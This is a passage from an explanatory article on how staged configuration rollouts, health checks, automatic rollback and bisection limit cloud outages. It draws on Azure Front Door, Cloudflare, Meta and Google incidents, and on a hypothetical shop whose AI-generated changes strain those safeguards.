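Microsoft's repairs increased the time a customer's change takes to reach all of Azure Front Door from 5–10 minutes to about 45. By March 2026, it was down to about 20 minutes, according to Tiwari and colleagues, who hoped to reach 15 by the end of April. In May, Microsoft still told customers to allow 20. Microsoft's *Azure Front Door frequently asked questions (FAQ)* now gives 15 minutes and explains that later changes wait in a queue until the first one finishes.

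If a company sends one change at a time and lets each finish, the wait determines how many it can make:

| Time per change | Changes in an eight-hour day | Changes in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 10 | 32 |
| 20 minutes | 24 | 72 |
| 15 minutes | 32 | 96 |
| 10 minutes | 48 | 144 |
| 5 minutes | 96 | 288 |

The company that makes 50 changes a day with AI would have to roll out each one in less than ten minutes to fit them all into working hours one at a time. If rollouts take longer, it has to continue them through the night, when fewer people are available to handle a failure, or else combine changes or let them overlap.

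Overlap is already normal at Cloudflare. In one week, it started more than 50 releases of the system that runs customers' programs on its network, and each often spread in parallel with the ones before and after it. The average number in progress at once follows from a simple rule:

```
changes in progress = changes per day × days each one takes

50 per day × half a working day = 25
```

When 25 changes are in progress, any of them could have caused a rise in failed payments. Comparing machines that have a particular change with machines that don't also becomes less clear, because either group may have received some of the other changes. Meta can often keep changes apart because it has many machines and records which ones have each change, so a rollback reverses only the change on trial. The shop has only three copies of its payment program, so it can't separate 25 changes that way.

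If a batch of 25 changes causes a fault, an automatic rollback system could return everything to the last known good configuration. This restores service quickly but also removes up to 24 good changes. The system then has to find the bad change, usually by bisecting: it applies half of the changes, checks whether the fault returns, and continues with whichever half contains it. For 25 changes this takes at most five rounds, or 75 minutes if each round needs a 15-minute wait. Bisecting can fail if two changes cause a fault only in combination, because they may end up in different halves. The Azure outage of 29 October needed a particular sequence of changes.

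False alarms may take more time than real faults. In the earlier example, checks and review let through five wrong changes a month, or one every four working days. If health checks wrongly stopped 2% of good rollouts, or about one a day, there would be four false alarms for every real fault, even if the health checks caught every real fault. KL and colleagues found that engineers stop investigating when most alarms are false, and that each false alarm lengthens the queue of waiting changes.

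Health checks also go out of date as the services they monitor change. If AI speeds up those changes, someone will have to adjust the checks more often. Meta is testing a machine-learning model for this on about 5% of its services.

Pausing all changes at risky times is the least selective way to reduce the load, and the changes still have to happen later. Microsoft had temporarily blocked updates to a group of network gateways, and when the block expired on 30 September 2026, many updates resumed within a short time and overwhelmed a system that the gateways depended on. Kurup proposes predicting risk instead, so that companies don't have to freeze harmless changes. The best model found 83% of the risky code changes on average, but Kurup didn't test it on cloud configuration.

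A slow rollout can itself cause a fault, because different parts of the system use different versions until it finishes. *A blue/green race condition in Azure Front Door* (adamwyatt.dev) describes a release in which these mixed versions left wrong content in Front Door's caches. At the time, a change could take 20 to 45 minutes to spread.

### Faults that leave the health measures unchanged

The shop's edit to "replicas: 2" would pass a staged rollout that started a week before the sale. Two copies can handle ordinary traffic, so payments would succeed and every measure would stay within its limits. KL and colleagues mention faults that appear only after hours of traffic, some of which a company can catch by waiting longer. To catch this one, the shop would have to wait until the sale, which would be too late.

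Engineers can find some delayed failures early by causing them on purpose. If the shop shut down one copy of the payment program during each rollout, "replicas: 1" would fail immediately, because no copy would be left. To expose "replicas: 2", the shop would have to simulate the sale's traffic, which somebody would do only if they remembered the sale.

Staged rollout is much better at catching policies that grant too little access than ones that create security holes by granting too much. If the policy were too strict, payments would fail within seconds and the rollout would stop. With the stray hyphen in place, the payment program can still reach its database, and nothing slows down or crashes when other programs can reach the database too. In Zhou and colleagues' test, though, the models granted too much access more often than too little.

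Automatic rollback can even undo a security fix. If the shop closed a dangerous connection that one of its reports still used, the report would start to fail, and the software might restore the connection.

The health measures may detect a deletion, but a rollback can't bring back lost data. Staging limits a mistaken deletion to the first group, which helps if that group is one of a thousand caches but not if it holds the shop's only payment database.

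A rollout also tests a change only under the conditions that occur during the rollout. Microsoft takes two to three weeks to release new Front Door software, but this process missed the bugs that customers' changes triggered in October 2025. Google's faulty quota code likewise reached every region before the blank fields that crashed it appeared.

Finally, people skip the stages when they are in a hurry. Cloudflare caused an outage of about 25 minutes on 5 December 2025 when it changed its configuration to protect customers against a newly discovered flaw in widely used web software. Engineers bypassed the safeguards in Microsoft's Front Door incident of 9 October, and Microsoft has since required clean-ups to go through the same stages as other changes.

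Such a rule delays protection when the change is a defense. Front Door's daily updates of attack signatures go through stages with more than 12 hours of waiting, and customers don't have the new protection until the update reaches them. Companies will have to choose between staging a defense and releasing it immediately more often now that AI models are finding so many security flaws.

### Evidence that these designs reduce incidents

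The best evidence comes from real failures in which part of a design worked. In Cloudflare's February 2026 outage, about three-quarters of the customer prefixes survived because the clean-up task ran slowly enough for an engineer to stop it. Only the slow pace helped, because the planned system of health checks and quick rollback was not yet in use for those records. Microsoft's network gateways also reconnected in September 2026 using last known good configurations.

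Microsoft also tested its repairs in a January 2026 drill, in which engineers deliberately gave Front Door a faulty configuration. The Food Taster crashed as intended, the system halted the update within about five seconds, and customer traffic was not affected. This shows that the mechanism works on a fault that engineers chose with the October outages in mind. Microsoft still advises customers with critical services to have another route for their traffic in case Front Door is temporarily unavailable.

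Testing health checks against old data has a similar limit, because it can show whether a check would have caught past faults but not whether it will catch new kinds. Meta lets teams replay a proposed check on 30 days of measurements, including known incidents, and Cloudflare keeps a year of data for this purpose.

Meta is the only one of the three to publish a measured improvement over time. In one year, its false-alarm rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 randomly chosen failures and found that the company's figure was about right. But a company can also reduce false alarms by loosening its thresholds until the checks miss real faults, as KL and colleagues warn. They estimate how many faults each check catches but don't publish the results. They write that the system prevents "a significant number" of serious incidents a year but don't give the number. Meta also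 has no unprotected changes to compare with, since every change has to pass through the system.

Cloudflare makes the boldest claim with the least data behind it. It says its completed work "would have avoided" the outages of November and December 2025. That is plausible, because its engineers designed the work around those two outages, but it is a judgment made in hindsight. In August 2026, Cloudflare's page of post-mortems listed no outage after the work was finished. The page also omitted the outage of 20 February, so a missing entry is weak evidence that no outage occurred. Cloudflare's teams bring configurations into Snapstone as they identify risks, so the company could compare how often each kind of configuration caused an incident before and after the move, but it has not published such a comparison.
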